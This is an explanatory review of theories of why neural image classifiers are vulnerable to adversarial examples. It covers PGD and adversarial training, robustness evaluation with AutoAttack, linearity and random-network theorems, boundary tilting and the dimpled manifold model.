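# Why neural networks are adversarially vulnerable: explanations and theoretical limits

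## What adversarial examples are and what an explanation has to account for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In the best-known cases, a neural network labels a photograph correctly but mislabels an altered copy that looks identical to a person. Researchers have known since 2013 that accurate networks have this weakness, and they have written thousands of papers on how to exploit, reduce and explain it, but they have not agreed on a cause. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) lists four older proposals and adds a fifth. The older proposals are that networks behave almost linearly, that they rely on predictive but fragile patterns, that their decision boundaries are badly placed, and that high-dimensional geometry makes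 the problem unavoidable.

### Classifiers, budgets and robust accuracy

An image classifier is a function from lists of numbers to labels. CIFAR-10, the dataset used in most of the experiments in this field, consists of colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and airplane. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour intensities per pixel, so the classifier's input is a list of 3,072 numbers. Intensities come in steps of 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest score.

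An attacker adds a vector δ of 3,072 small changes to an image x. The perturbation budget ε is the maximum size of δ, measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under the usual CIFAR-10 budget, ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker may shift each of the 3,072 numbers by up to 8 intensity steps, about 3% of the range. Shifting every number by the full 8 steps gives δ an ℓ2 norm of (8/255) × √3072 ≈ 1.74. The usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5, which lets the attacker change every number by slightly more than 2 steps or a single number by half the full range.

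Researchers choose such budgets so that no change within them alters the true label. The budgets are more a convenience than a model of human sight, because a slight rotation of a photograph can easily exceed them even though people would still see the same object. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, therefore call robustness to small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes necessary but not sufficient.

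Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Leaving an image unchanged counts as one of these perturbations, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

### The discovery

Attacks of this general kind are older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the subject, dates the first ones to 2004, against linear spam filters. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013, extended them to support vector machines with curved boundaries and to small neural networks. These classifiers compute a score that is positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker starts from a malicious input and moves it step by step in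 the direction that lowers the score fastest, staying within a fixed distance of the start.

They tried this on malicious PDF files, where adding content is easy but removing it is hard. Adding 5 to 10 keywords got almost every file past a linear support vector machine. Attacks worked nearly as well when they were designed against a substitute detector trained on 100 files, with labels obtained by querying the real one. This work did not require the changes to be invisible.

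Invisibility was what made Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, so surprising. They had assumed, as most people did, that a good classifier gives the same answer throughout a small neighbourhood of an image. To test this they looked for the shortest change r, in ℓ2 length, that would give an image x a chosen wrong label l. The exact problem is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum instead,

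c·|r| + loss(x + r, l),

keeping x + r a valid image and searching over the weight c for a solution that the network did label l. The search succeeded for every image on every network they studied. With AlexNet, then a leading network for photographs, they turned a set of randomly chosen pictures into "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065, less than two intensity steps.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested, only as a possibility, that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of extremely low probability. A test set would then practically never contain one, which would explain how a vulnerable network can still have high test accuracy. Yet the pockets would be dense, much as the rational numbers are among the reals, so almost every test image would have one close by. This doesn't explain why training would produce such pockets, or why different networks would share them, as they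 had also found. Depth is also unlikely to be the cause. In their experiments on handwritten digits, a linear classifier with no hidden layers was fooled by changes about as small as those that fooled networks with two. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy complained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that people still interpreted the result as a flaw of deep networks in particular.

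### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as a network with parameters θ does worse on an input x whose correct label is y. Ordinary training looks for the θ that makes the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for the θ that makes the average *worst* loss within the budget small:

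min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E stands for the average over images and labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the trainer's.

Exact methods for the inner maximum do not scale to large networks. Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite the name, climbs the loss. At ε = 8/255 it runs like this:

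1. Add a random amount between −8/255 and 8/255 to each of the image's 3,072 numbers.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss: for each number, how fast the loss rises as that number rises.
3. Move every number by a fixed step of 2/255, upwards where its gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative.
4. Project back into the allowed set. Any number that has strayed more than 8/255 from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 1, returns to the nearest permitted value.
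5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and α for the step size, each round computes

x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)) ].

If a pixel value is originally 100 on the 0-to-255 scale and the budget is 8, any value from 92 to 108 is allowed. If the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient is positive for two steps of size 2, the value moves to 107 and then to 109, and the projection returns it to 108. The older fast gradient sign method starts from the original image and takes a single step the size of the whole budget.

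Mądry and colleagues trained their networks by replacing each image with the version PGD produced after 7 rounds, then updating θ as usual. A theorem by Danskin justifies this for smooth functions and exact maximisers. Neither condition holds in practice, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily. When they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images, it reached many maxima that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under 20 rounds of PGD. The conjecture has held up well, at least for this network. The public leaderboard RobustBench, which uses a stronger set of attacks, lists 44.04% for their method.

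### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

An attack that finds a misclassified image within the budget proves that the network is not robust on that image, but a failed attack doesn't prove robustness, because a better one might succeed. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues point out that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so nobody expects an efficient general method. Certification methods instead prove lower bounds, which are often far below the true value.

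The upper bound can be very loose. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give a simple example. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by 1,000 changes none of its decisions, but the probability of the top class then rounds to exactly 1 in the computer's arithmetic, and the gradient of the standard loss becomes zero. PGD has no direction to move in, so a fragile network appears robust. Biggio and colleagues had already encountered a similar problem. Their neural networks looked harder to evade than their support vector machines, mainly because the score was so flat that gradient descent stalled.

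Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them with a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled. Another looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models with a version that used slightly more computation, and it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all cases but one. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

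RobustBench applies AutoAttack to submitted models under fixed budgets and ranks them. It excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimisation loop at test time, since these designs tend to hinder attacks without removing adversarial examples. Both tools are still the usual way to measure robustness, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the benchmark's standard tool. However, like the results of any other attack, AutoAttack's results are only upper bounds on robust accuracy. One leaderboard entry falls from 71.28% to 64.20% when the attacker adds perturbations made for a related network, and another falls from 18.50% to 7.40% after extra restarts.

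### Three definitions that theorems use

So far "wrong answer" has needed no explanation. In theorems it does, since a perturbation might in principle change what the right answer is. Write f(x) for the classifier's label, c(x) for the true label, and x′ for the perturbed input. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three conditions in use:

- *Prediction change:* f(x′) ≠ f(x). The classifier's answer differs from its own earlier answer.
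- *Error region:* f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The answer is wrong for the perturbed input itself.
- *Corrupted instance:* f(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer differs from the true label of the original input.

All three coincide if the classifier is right about x and the perturbation is too small to change the true label. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) note in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that this is roughly the situation in image experiments.

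The prediction-change, corrupted-instance and error-region definitions can disagree even when the classifier is perfect. Suppose the input is a single number whose true label is "high" from 0.5 upwards and "low" below, and the classifier follows exactly this rule. An attacker who can change the input by at most 0.02 moves 0.49 to 0.51. The prediction changes and no longer matches the original true label, so 0.51 is an adversarial example under both the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. It is not one under the error-region definition, because "high" is the correct answer for 0.51, and no attack on a perfect classifier can succeed under that definition because the classifier makes no errors.

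The disagreement can also go the other way. Diochnos and colleagues study rules on strings of random bits that answer "yes" only if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule checks 5 bits, and the learned rule checks those 5 and 95 others. By their formulas, changing the learned rule's answer takes about 50 flips on average, which makes it look very robust. But reaching a misclassified string takes at most 6 flips on average, because setting the 5 relevant bits to 1 makes the true rule answer "yes" while the learned rule still answers "no".

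So the meaning of a theorem that adversarial examples are unavoidable depends on which definition it uses. A theorem that uses the error-region definition can only apply to classifiers that already make some mistakes. One that uses either of the other definitions may also apply to perfect classifiers, but then some of the adversarial examples it counts may be inputs whose true label changed.

### The facts to be explained

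Explaining why adversarial examples exist is not enough, because several quite different mechanisms would produce them. The experimental record is more specific than that.

- **Almost every standard network has them, for almost every input.** The ordinarily trained network on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%.
- **Random noise of the same size rarely fools a network**, since its many small pushes mostly cancel out. Szegedy and colleagues built perturbations that raised the error of a digit classifier from 2% to 100%. Gaussian noise of about the same strength left it at 2.2%.
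- **Attacks transfer.** When they enlarged those perturbations by more than half, the same images fooled a differently shaped network 98% of the time, and a network trained on entirely separate images 43% of the time. Noise of that strength caused under 3% error in both. An explanation that rests on the accidents of a single training run has trouble here.
- **To people the perturbations look like faint noise, if they see them at all.** Whatever the network responds to, it is not what a person would point to as evidence of an ostrich.
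- **Adversarial training helps, but only partly.** It took CIFAR-10 robust accuracy from zero to about 45% in 2017, and the leaderboard's top entry, from 2024, stands at 73.71%, still well short of ordinary clean accuracy.
- **Robust networks have more interpretable gradients.** The input gradient of a standard network looks like static when displayed as a picture. That of an adversarially trained network tends to follow the edges and shapes of the object. Nobody asked for this in the training formula, which mentions only labels and a budget.

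## Many small changes that add up: linearity and random networks

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that even a classifier that only adds up weighted pixel values is vulnerable if it has enough pixels. Their explanation does not rely on strange pockets of input space.

Such a classifier computes a score w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, where d is the number of coordinates, and picks one of two labels depending on whether the score exceeds a threshold. Adding δ to the input changes the score by w·δ. An attacker who may shift each coordinate by at most ε does best to shift every one by the full ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The score then rises by

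w·δ = ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights have average size m, the rise is εmd. It grows with the number of pixels, while the change to each pixel stays the same.

Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images, with d = 3,072, has weights that are all plus or minus 1/√3072 ≈ 0.018, so that w has length 1. With the usual budget of 8/255, the aligned perturbation moves the score by 3,072 × 0.018 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74. If a coin toss decides the sign of each pixel's change instead, the 3,072 contributions are just as large, but most of them cancel, and the total is typically about √3072 × 0.018 × 8/255 ≈ 0.031. Both perturbations change every pixel by 8 intensity steps, but the aligned one moves the score √3072 ≈ 55 times as far.

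Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that they come close. The most popular building block, the ReLU, passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Designers favour such units because nearly linear functions are easy to train. If a network's loss is roughly linear around an image, the input gradient plays the part of w, and the best perturbation is

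δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

The fast gradient sign method takes this single step, which is exactly the worst perturbation for a two-class linear classifier. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, changing each pixel by up to 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale gave a linear classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A neural network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On rescaled CIFAR-10 images, a convolutional network reached 87.15% error. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" takes the success of so crude an attack as evidence for the linear view. Training the MNIST network on examples made by the attack reduced its error on such examples to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2%, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel.

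### Classifiers that look stable under noise

The same cancellation makes a vulnerable network look safe when tested with random noise. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart. In the median problem, adversarial perturbations worked on 90% of test images. For each of these images, they drew 2,000 random perturbations, with lengths up to a chosen multiple of the adversarial perturbation's, and checked whether any changed the label. At twice the length, at least one did for 0.17% of the images, at five times for 2.6%, and at ten times for 41%. On 1,000-class ImageNet, where each image had 150,528 pixel values, noise at ten times the adversarial length changed the label for only 2.5% of the images on which a standard network was vulnerable.

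They also proved a bound for the simplest case. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance s from an image, and the noise comes uniformly from a ball of radius r around it. The chance that a single draw crosses the boundary is at most

½ (1 − s²/r²)^(d/2).

With d = 3,072 and r = 10s, this is about one in ten million, so 2,000 draws would succeed on about one in 5,000 images, far below the measured 41%. The difference may arise because real boundaries curve towards the image, or because the attack missed the shortest perturbation. If the true distance were half of what the attack found, the formula would allow noise to succeed on nearly every image.

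Testing with random noise fails to reveal the weakness here because typical images keep some distance from the boundary, which is a desirable property. Sutton and colleagues also constructed a case where that distance shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows, and random noise does reveal the weakness in that case. When they added noise during training instead, it did little to protect against attacks and reduced accuracy a lot.

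### Why linearity does not suffice

This explains why aligned changes move the score more than random ones, but not why they can be so small. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the score, w·x, is also a sum over d coordinates. If it grows as fast as the attacker's contribution, adding pixels doesn't reduce the change needed per pixel. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. The change needed per pixel stayed about the same, although the dimension had grown more than fiftyfold.

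They also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples, even though the input has 10,000 dimensions. The images are 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class puts nearly equal weights on the right half and almost no weight on the left. To reach its decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey, and a person would also call that image halfway between the classes.

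Tanay and Griffin argued that even on MNIST, linear classifiers have a milder version of the problem. The perturbations are plainly visible, unlike the imperceptible ones that can change the class of a photograph. The MNIST perturbations look like the average 3 minus the average 7, a difference that a classifier of 3s and 7s can sensibly respond to. The next section covers Tanay and Griffin's own proposal, that the boundary tilts until it lies close to the data.

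Their argument about growth holds only when the weights are poorly aligned with whatever separates the classes. An attack on a linear classifier succeeds when ε‖w‖₁ is larger than the score's distance from the threshold. In the black-and-white problem, every pixel on the right pushes the score the same way, so this distance grows like d and the attacker gains nothing from extra pixels. If the weights are nearly unrelated to the image, the contributions to the score largely cancel and the distance grows only like √d. The attacker's contribution still grows like d, so in high dimensions it easily exceeds the distance.

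### Robust networks are more linear

Measurements have found that networks that resist attacks are more linear than those that don't, the opposite of what we would expect if near-linearity caused the vulnerability. Before these measurements, Goodfellow and colleagues had expected a conflict between linear networks that are easy to train and non-linear ones that resist perturbation.

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) briefly trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network further on adversarial examples, which sharply reduced the curvature of its loss around test images. At an attack budget of 4/255, one step of the fast gradient sign method left the original network with 38.0% accuracy, and 20 steps of PGD left it with 0.2%. After the extra training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. If a loss is exactly linear, the single step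 is already the best attack and further steps gain nothing. The network came close to this only after the extra training.

They also worked out why curvature helps the attacker. Let g be the length of the gradient, c the increase in loss that the attacker needs, and ν the largest curvature of the loss. If the gradient points along the most curved direction, a quadratic approximation gives the shortest successful perturbation a length of

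(g/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1).

With g = c = 1, this length is close to 1 when the curvature is close to zero. A curvature of 4 reduces it to (√9 − 1)/4 = 0.5. Penalising curvature directly, without training on adversarial examples, raised accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 0.0% to 36.3%, while adversarial training reached 43.7%.

A ReLU network is made of linear pieces joined at creases. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counts the pieces along different lines leading away from an image and finds that the fast-gradient direction crosses significantly more of them than a random direction does. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. That conclusion is too strong, because the function can stay almost linear along a line that crosses many creases if each crease bends it only slightly. The gap between 38.0% and 0.2% is better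 evidence.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, separated the two effects. They define γ as the largest error that the linear approximation of the loss makes anywhere within the budget. For every allowed δ,

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |δ · ∇L(x)| + γ.

The first term on the right is the one Goodfellow and colleagues considered, and it is at most ε‖∇L(x)‖₁. Their account leaves out the second term, γ. Making the loss linear removes γ, but it also limits the gradient term, because the usual training loss cannot be negative. If the loss were almost zero at x and rose steeply along a straight line in one direction, the same line would take it below zero in the opposite direction. So around a confidently and correctly classified image, a loss that is linear across the whole budget must also be nearly flat.

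Much of the apparent contradiction disappears because the linear explanation concerns class scores, which can be both linear and steep, whereas the later experiments made the loss more linear. Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a penalty on both terms and kept 52.81% accuracy under their strongest attack at 8/255, compared with 49.79% for adversarial training of the same architecture.

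The hypothesis is right that small changes add up. Thousands of tiny changes along the gradient reinforce each other, and this alone does great damage, since a single straight step cut the ordinary network's accuracy by more than half. But the vulnerability comes from a steep slope rather than from linearity itself, and curvature makes it worse in ordinary networks.

### How steepness grows with the number of pixels

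In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) attribute the steep slope to how networks are initialized. Engineers choose the initial weights at random, with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs, so that signals neither explode nor die out from layer to layer. In a single unit with d inputs, a typical weight then has size 1/√d, so ‖w‖₁ is about d/√d = √d. An attack with budget ε therefore moves the output by about ε√d. This corrects Goodfellow and colleagues, who had predicted growth proportional to d because they assumed the typical weight size doesn't depend on d.

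They proved that the same √d scaling holds at initialisation for nearly all common feedforward architectures, however the layers are arranged. To be safe at any resolution, a network would need gradients whose typical entry shrinks faster than 1/d, but standard initialisation gives 1/√d. They attribute this vulnerability to the classifier rather than the images, because a sharper picture contains more information about its subject and should in principle be easier to classify.

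In their experiments, vulnerability still depended on dimension after both ordinary training and adversarial training with PGD, but this dependence weakened and eventually vanished as they penalised the gradients more strongly. Average gradient size and vulnerability were closely correlated. Two other results suggest that training alone does not remove the problem. Continuing to train after the loss had reached its minimum could still improve test accuracy, but greatly reduce robustness. Gradients were also much larger on test images than on training images, as if the networks returned to something like their initial state away from the training data.

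### Networks with random weights

Theorems about networks in that initial state, with random weights, use the prediction-change definition because an untrained network hasn't learned any correct answers for an attack to change. The label is the sign of the network's output, and an attack succeeds if it flips the sign.

Even a single random unit shows the size of the effect. Suppose its d weights are random with variance 1/d, so the weight vector w has length about 1, and the entries of the input x have size about 1, so x has length about √d. The terms of the output w·x mostly cancel, so the output is typically about 1 in size. Moving x directly against w by a distance of about 1 cancels the output and flips its sign. This step is about 1/√d of the input's length, which is 1/55, or 1.8%, for d = 3,072. No attacker can do much better, because the output changes fastest along w.

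For deep networks the proof has the same outline. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, reduce it to three facts, each of which holds with high probability for an input x with entries of bounded size:

1. The output at x is at most a in absolute value, for some constant a.
2. The gradient at x has length at least C, for some constant C.
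3. Within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient differs from its value at x by at most C/3 in length.

By the second and third facts, the gradient's length is at least C − C/3 = 2C/3 throughout this neighbourhood. Suppose the output at x is positive and the attacker follows the gradient downhill for a distance of 2a/C. The output then falls by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3. Since it started at a or less, it becomes negative. The distance 2a/C does not depend on d, while the input's length is of order √d, so the ratio of the two is again a constant times 1/√d.

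The third fact, near-linearity, is the hard one. It holds because the gradient of a large random network is spread thinly over its coordinates, so a short move cannot change the gradient much.

Mathematicians have extended the theorem to ever more kinds of network:

- Daniely and Shacham, in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), proved it for fully connected ReLU networks of constant depth, at a relative distance of 1/√d up to logarithmic factors. They needed each layer to be much narrower than the one before, which few real networks satisfy.
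- Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri, Gidel and Tachet des Combes (2021) dropped this requirement for networks with two layers, and found the same behaviour in experiments with deeper ones.
- Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021), covered any constant depth, as long as no layer is out of all proportion to the others (the widths must be polynomially related). The gradient of a ReLU network jumps at every crease, so they had to show that the jumps matter less and less as the layers get wider.
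- Montanari and Wu (2023), as Daniely and Mehalel recount, removed the remaining conditions on width.

All of these results concern fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit of the previous layer. Image classifiers are usually convolutional and apply the same small set of weights at every position. Daniely (2025) proved that random convolutional networks have adversarial examples too, but at a longer distance than necessary and without a way of finding them. In February 2026 Daniely and Mehalel resolved both problems by proving that a single gradient step of constant length, essentially the shortest possible, flips the label with probability at least 0.95. In exchange, they assume constant depth, widths that do not grow much from layer to layer, and a smooth activation function. The smoothness requirement excludes ReLU but allows smooth versions of it, and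 they conjecture that the result holds for ReLU as well.

### From random weights to trained ones

Random networks are vulnerable before any training, so adversarial examples can arise without misleading patterns in the training images. It is less clear how much of this carries over to trained networks, because training changes the weights and could in principle remove the vulnerability.

*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Ullah, Mianjy and Arora, 2022) ruled this out for lazy training, in which a network is so wide that its weights barely leave their random starting values, yet their small movements together are enough to fit the data. Such networks can provably learn to classify well, but a single gradient step on the input still fools them. This makes sense because a network that stays so close to its starting weights also keeps a similar input gradient. The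 weights of practical networks usually move much further, so the theorem rarely applies to them directly. Gradient methods can also lead to fragile solutions for other reasons. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022), discussed in a later section, proves this for certain two-layer networks even where robust solutions exist.

Gao, Lu and colleagues object to explanations that rest on the gap between random and worst-case perturbations, because every classifier has such a gap. In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks* (2026), they compare networks with the best possible classifier instead. In their main example, the best classifier tolerates random perturbations of length about d and worst-case ones of about √d, while the network tolerates random perturbations of about √d and worst-case ones of constant length. Both have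 a gap of about √d, which would be the factor of 55 in the CIFAR-10 calculation. That gap doesn't explain why the network's tolerance to each kind of perturbation is lower than the best classifier's by another factor of √d.

Gao and colleagues use the term feature compression for a decision that depends on only a small part of what distinguishes the classes. Their example consists of d random points in d dimensions, each with its own label. Any two points are about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest point withstands every perturbation shorter than half that distance, which is about 39 for d = 3,072. Now take a linear network that outputs exactly 1 for the correct class of each point and 0 for all other classes. The weights for one class must be perpendicular to the d − 1 other points, which leaves only one possible direction. The point has length 55, but its component along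 this direction is only about 1. An attacker who removes that component brings the score of the correct class to zero, and a second change of similar size raises the score of another class to 1.

The tests are small. In linear networks trained on a related problem with d = 12, the ratio of the network's robustness to the best classifier's averaged 0.36, compared with a predicted 0.33. These averages exclude runs that did not reach perfect training accuracy or did not end with the weights the theory assumes. The tests on real images cover five MNIST digits and four ImageNet photographs. Getting a picture of an English springer classified as an Afghan hound took a perturbation 6% to 8% as long as half the distance to the closest Afghan hound picture they had. But photographs of different dogs also differ in pose and background, so half the distance between them probably overstates the perturbation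 an ideal classifier could tolerate. The evidence better fits the more cautious title of a shorter version of the work, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*.

Gao and colleagues present their account as a rival to that of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues because it attributes vulnerability to the gradient's angle rather than its size. But angle and size are hard to separate. Along the straight line from an image of one class to the nearest image of another, the difference between the two class scores has to change by some amount D over a distance ℓ. If the gradient makes an angle θ with this line, its length must average about D/(ℓ cos θ). A gradient that points mostly in other directions therefore has to be large to separate the classes at all, and an attacker can follow it directly.

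## Decision boundaries and directions outside the data

Natural images hardly vary in most of the directions open to an attacker. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 intensities, and choosing them at random produces something like television static and practically never a recognizable object. Researchers therefore assume that natural images lie on or near a data manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found that 216 of the 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10. These directions give only a flat approximation to a surface that is presumably curved. Koulakis and Seibold, in *The data manifold under the microscope*, note that the geometry of real datasets can be estimated only coarsely.

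Training penalises wrong answers only on the data manifold. If the decision boundary separates the classes correctly there, the training error is the same whether the boundary leaves the manifold at a right angle or runs almost parallel to it.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin based their explanation on this freedom. Suppose inputs have two coordinates, and the second is 0 for every cat and dog. Cats have a first coordinate between 1 and 2, and dogs between −2 and −1. The rule "cat if x₁ > 0" separates them and keeps every animal at least 1 away from the boundary. The rule "cat if x₁ + 50x₂ > 0" gives these animals the same labels, because their x₂ is always 0, but its boundary is almost parallel to the line of data. Moving the cat at (1, 0) to (1, −0.021) lowers its score from 1 to −0.05, so the rule labels it a dog. Even the cat at (2, 0) is only 0.04 from the boundary.

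This also works when the data are only nearly flat. Tanay and Griffin calculated that when the variance is 1 in one direction and a millionth in another, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the low-variance direction changes the label of only 0.2% of the points. A test set would hardly reveal the tilt. They measure the strength of adversarial examples by the angle between the classifier's weights and the line joining the average images of the two classes. In the cat-and-dog example, this angle is 0 for the upright boundary and about 89 degrees for the tilted one.

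One explanation for the tilt of the decision boundary in linear classifiers is overfitting. Directions of low variance contain accidental differences between training images, and a weakly regularised support vector machine uses these differences to fit the last few training points. Strong regularisation brings the boundary back to the midpoint between the class averages.

### Weights that training never reaches

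Melamed and colleagues proved that a neural network can end up with a similar weakness without overfitting. Their network has d inputs and m hidden ReLU units and computes

N(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x).

The output weights uᵢ are fixed at plus or minus 1/√m. The entries of each wᵢ start out random, with variance 1/d, and gradient descent trains them. All the data lie in a flat subspace, with ℓ directions perpendicular to it. The argument takes three steps:

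1. Gradient descent changes wᵢ only by adding multiples of training inputs.
2. Those inputs have no component outside the subspace, so the part of wᵢ that points out of the subspace keeps its random initial value, however long training lasts.
3. If an input activates k of the m units, the part of its input gradient that points out of the subspace is a sum of k of these leftovers, each multiplied by plus or minus 1/√m. The sum has a typical length of √(kℓ/(md)).

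The theorem guarantees that the gradient has length at least √(kℓ/(2md)) with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). For d = 3,072, a data subspace of 216 dimensions and half the units active, the bound is 0.48. If the gradient stayed constant, changing the output by 1 would take a perturbation of length about 2, while an input with entries of size 1 has length 55.

The gradient may change as the input moves, but a further theorem shows that a perturbation perpendicular to the data still flips the label. The perturbation's length is at most a constant times N(x), provided that fixed fractions of the directions and of the relevant units are available. The proof requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), which allows at most 8 hidden units in the CIFAR-10 example. The theorem therefore supports the mechanism but gives little information about networks of practical size.

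The mechanism also suggests two remedies, both of which shrink the leftovers. One is to use smaller initial weights, with a standard deviation of about 1/d instead of 1/√d. The gradient out of the subspace then falls to at most 1/√d, and the estimated perturbation becomes as long as the input. The other is ℓ2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared weights. With step size η and penalty strength λ, it multiplies the leftovers by 1 − ηλ at every step, and fitting the data never increases them again. If ηλ is 0.0001, they shrink to 1.8% of their initial size in 40,000 steps.

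Melamed and colleagues trained a three-layer network with smaller initial weights on MNIST images projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. The distance to the decision boundary grew for unrestricted attacks and for attacks perpendicular to the data subspace, but hardly grew for attacks within it.

The theorem applies less exactly to photographs, because they vary at least slightly in nearly every direction, so training changes the weights in those directions too. Ordinary regularisation does not remove the vulnerability. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022), a standard CIFAR-10 network trained with weight decay, the usual form of ℓ2 regularisation, still had only 5.39% accuracy under PGD.

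### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed a general explanation of how the decision boundary comes to lie so close to the data. In their model, training first pulls the boundary towards the image manifold until the two nearly coincide almost everywhere. It then pushes shallow dimples into the boundary, so that it passes, for example, just below the cat images and just above the dog images. A steep slope in the network's output perpendicular to the manifold makes this easier, because even shallow dimples then give confident answers. An attacker only has to cross a dimple, and the perturbation looks like noise because it does not lead towards any real image of the other class. In this model, adversarial training makes the dimples deeper.

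Shamir and colleagues could observe both phases in networks with two or three inputs. For CIFAR-10, they tracked the average distance from test images to the boundary, which fell quickly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated without falling further. They also approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. They then restricted PGD to directions along or perpendicular to the resulting surface. On CIFAR-10, perpendicular attacks needed perturbations only 1% longer than unrestricted ones, while attacks along the surface needed perturbations 6.2 times as long. The attacks along the surface also changed images in ways that made sense to a viewer, such as recolouring a plane and shortening its wings to make it look like a bird.

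This evidence is weaker than it looks, because almost any direction is nearly perpendicular to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The CIFAR-10 surface had 128 dimensions out of 3,072, so a random vector would be about √(3072/128) = 4.9 times as long as its component along the surface. The ratio for adversarial perturbations was only slightly higher on CIFAR-10, at 5.6, and it was lower than for random vectors on MNIST and ImageNet. The surface also approximated the manifold poorly. Reconstructions of CIFAR-10 images were on average 7.88 away from the originals, while the adversarial perturbations were only about 0.3 long.

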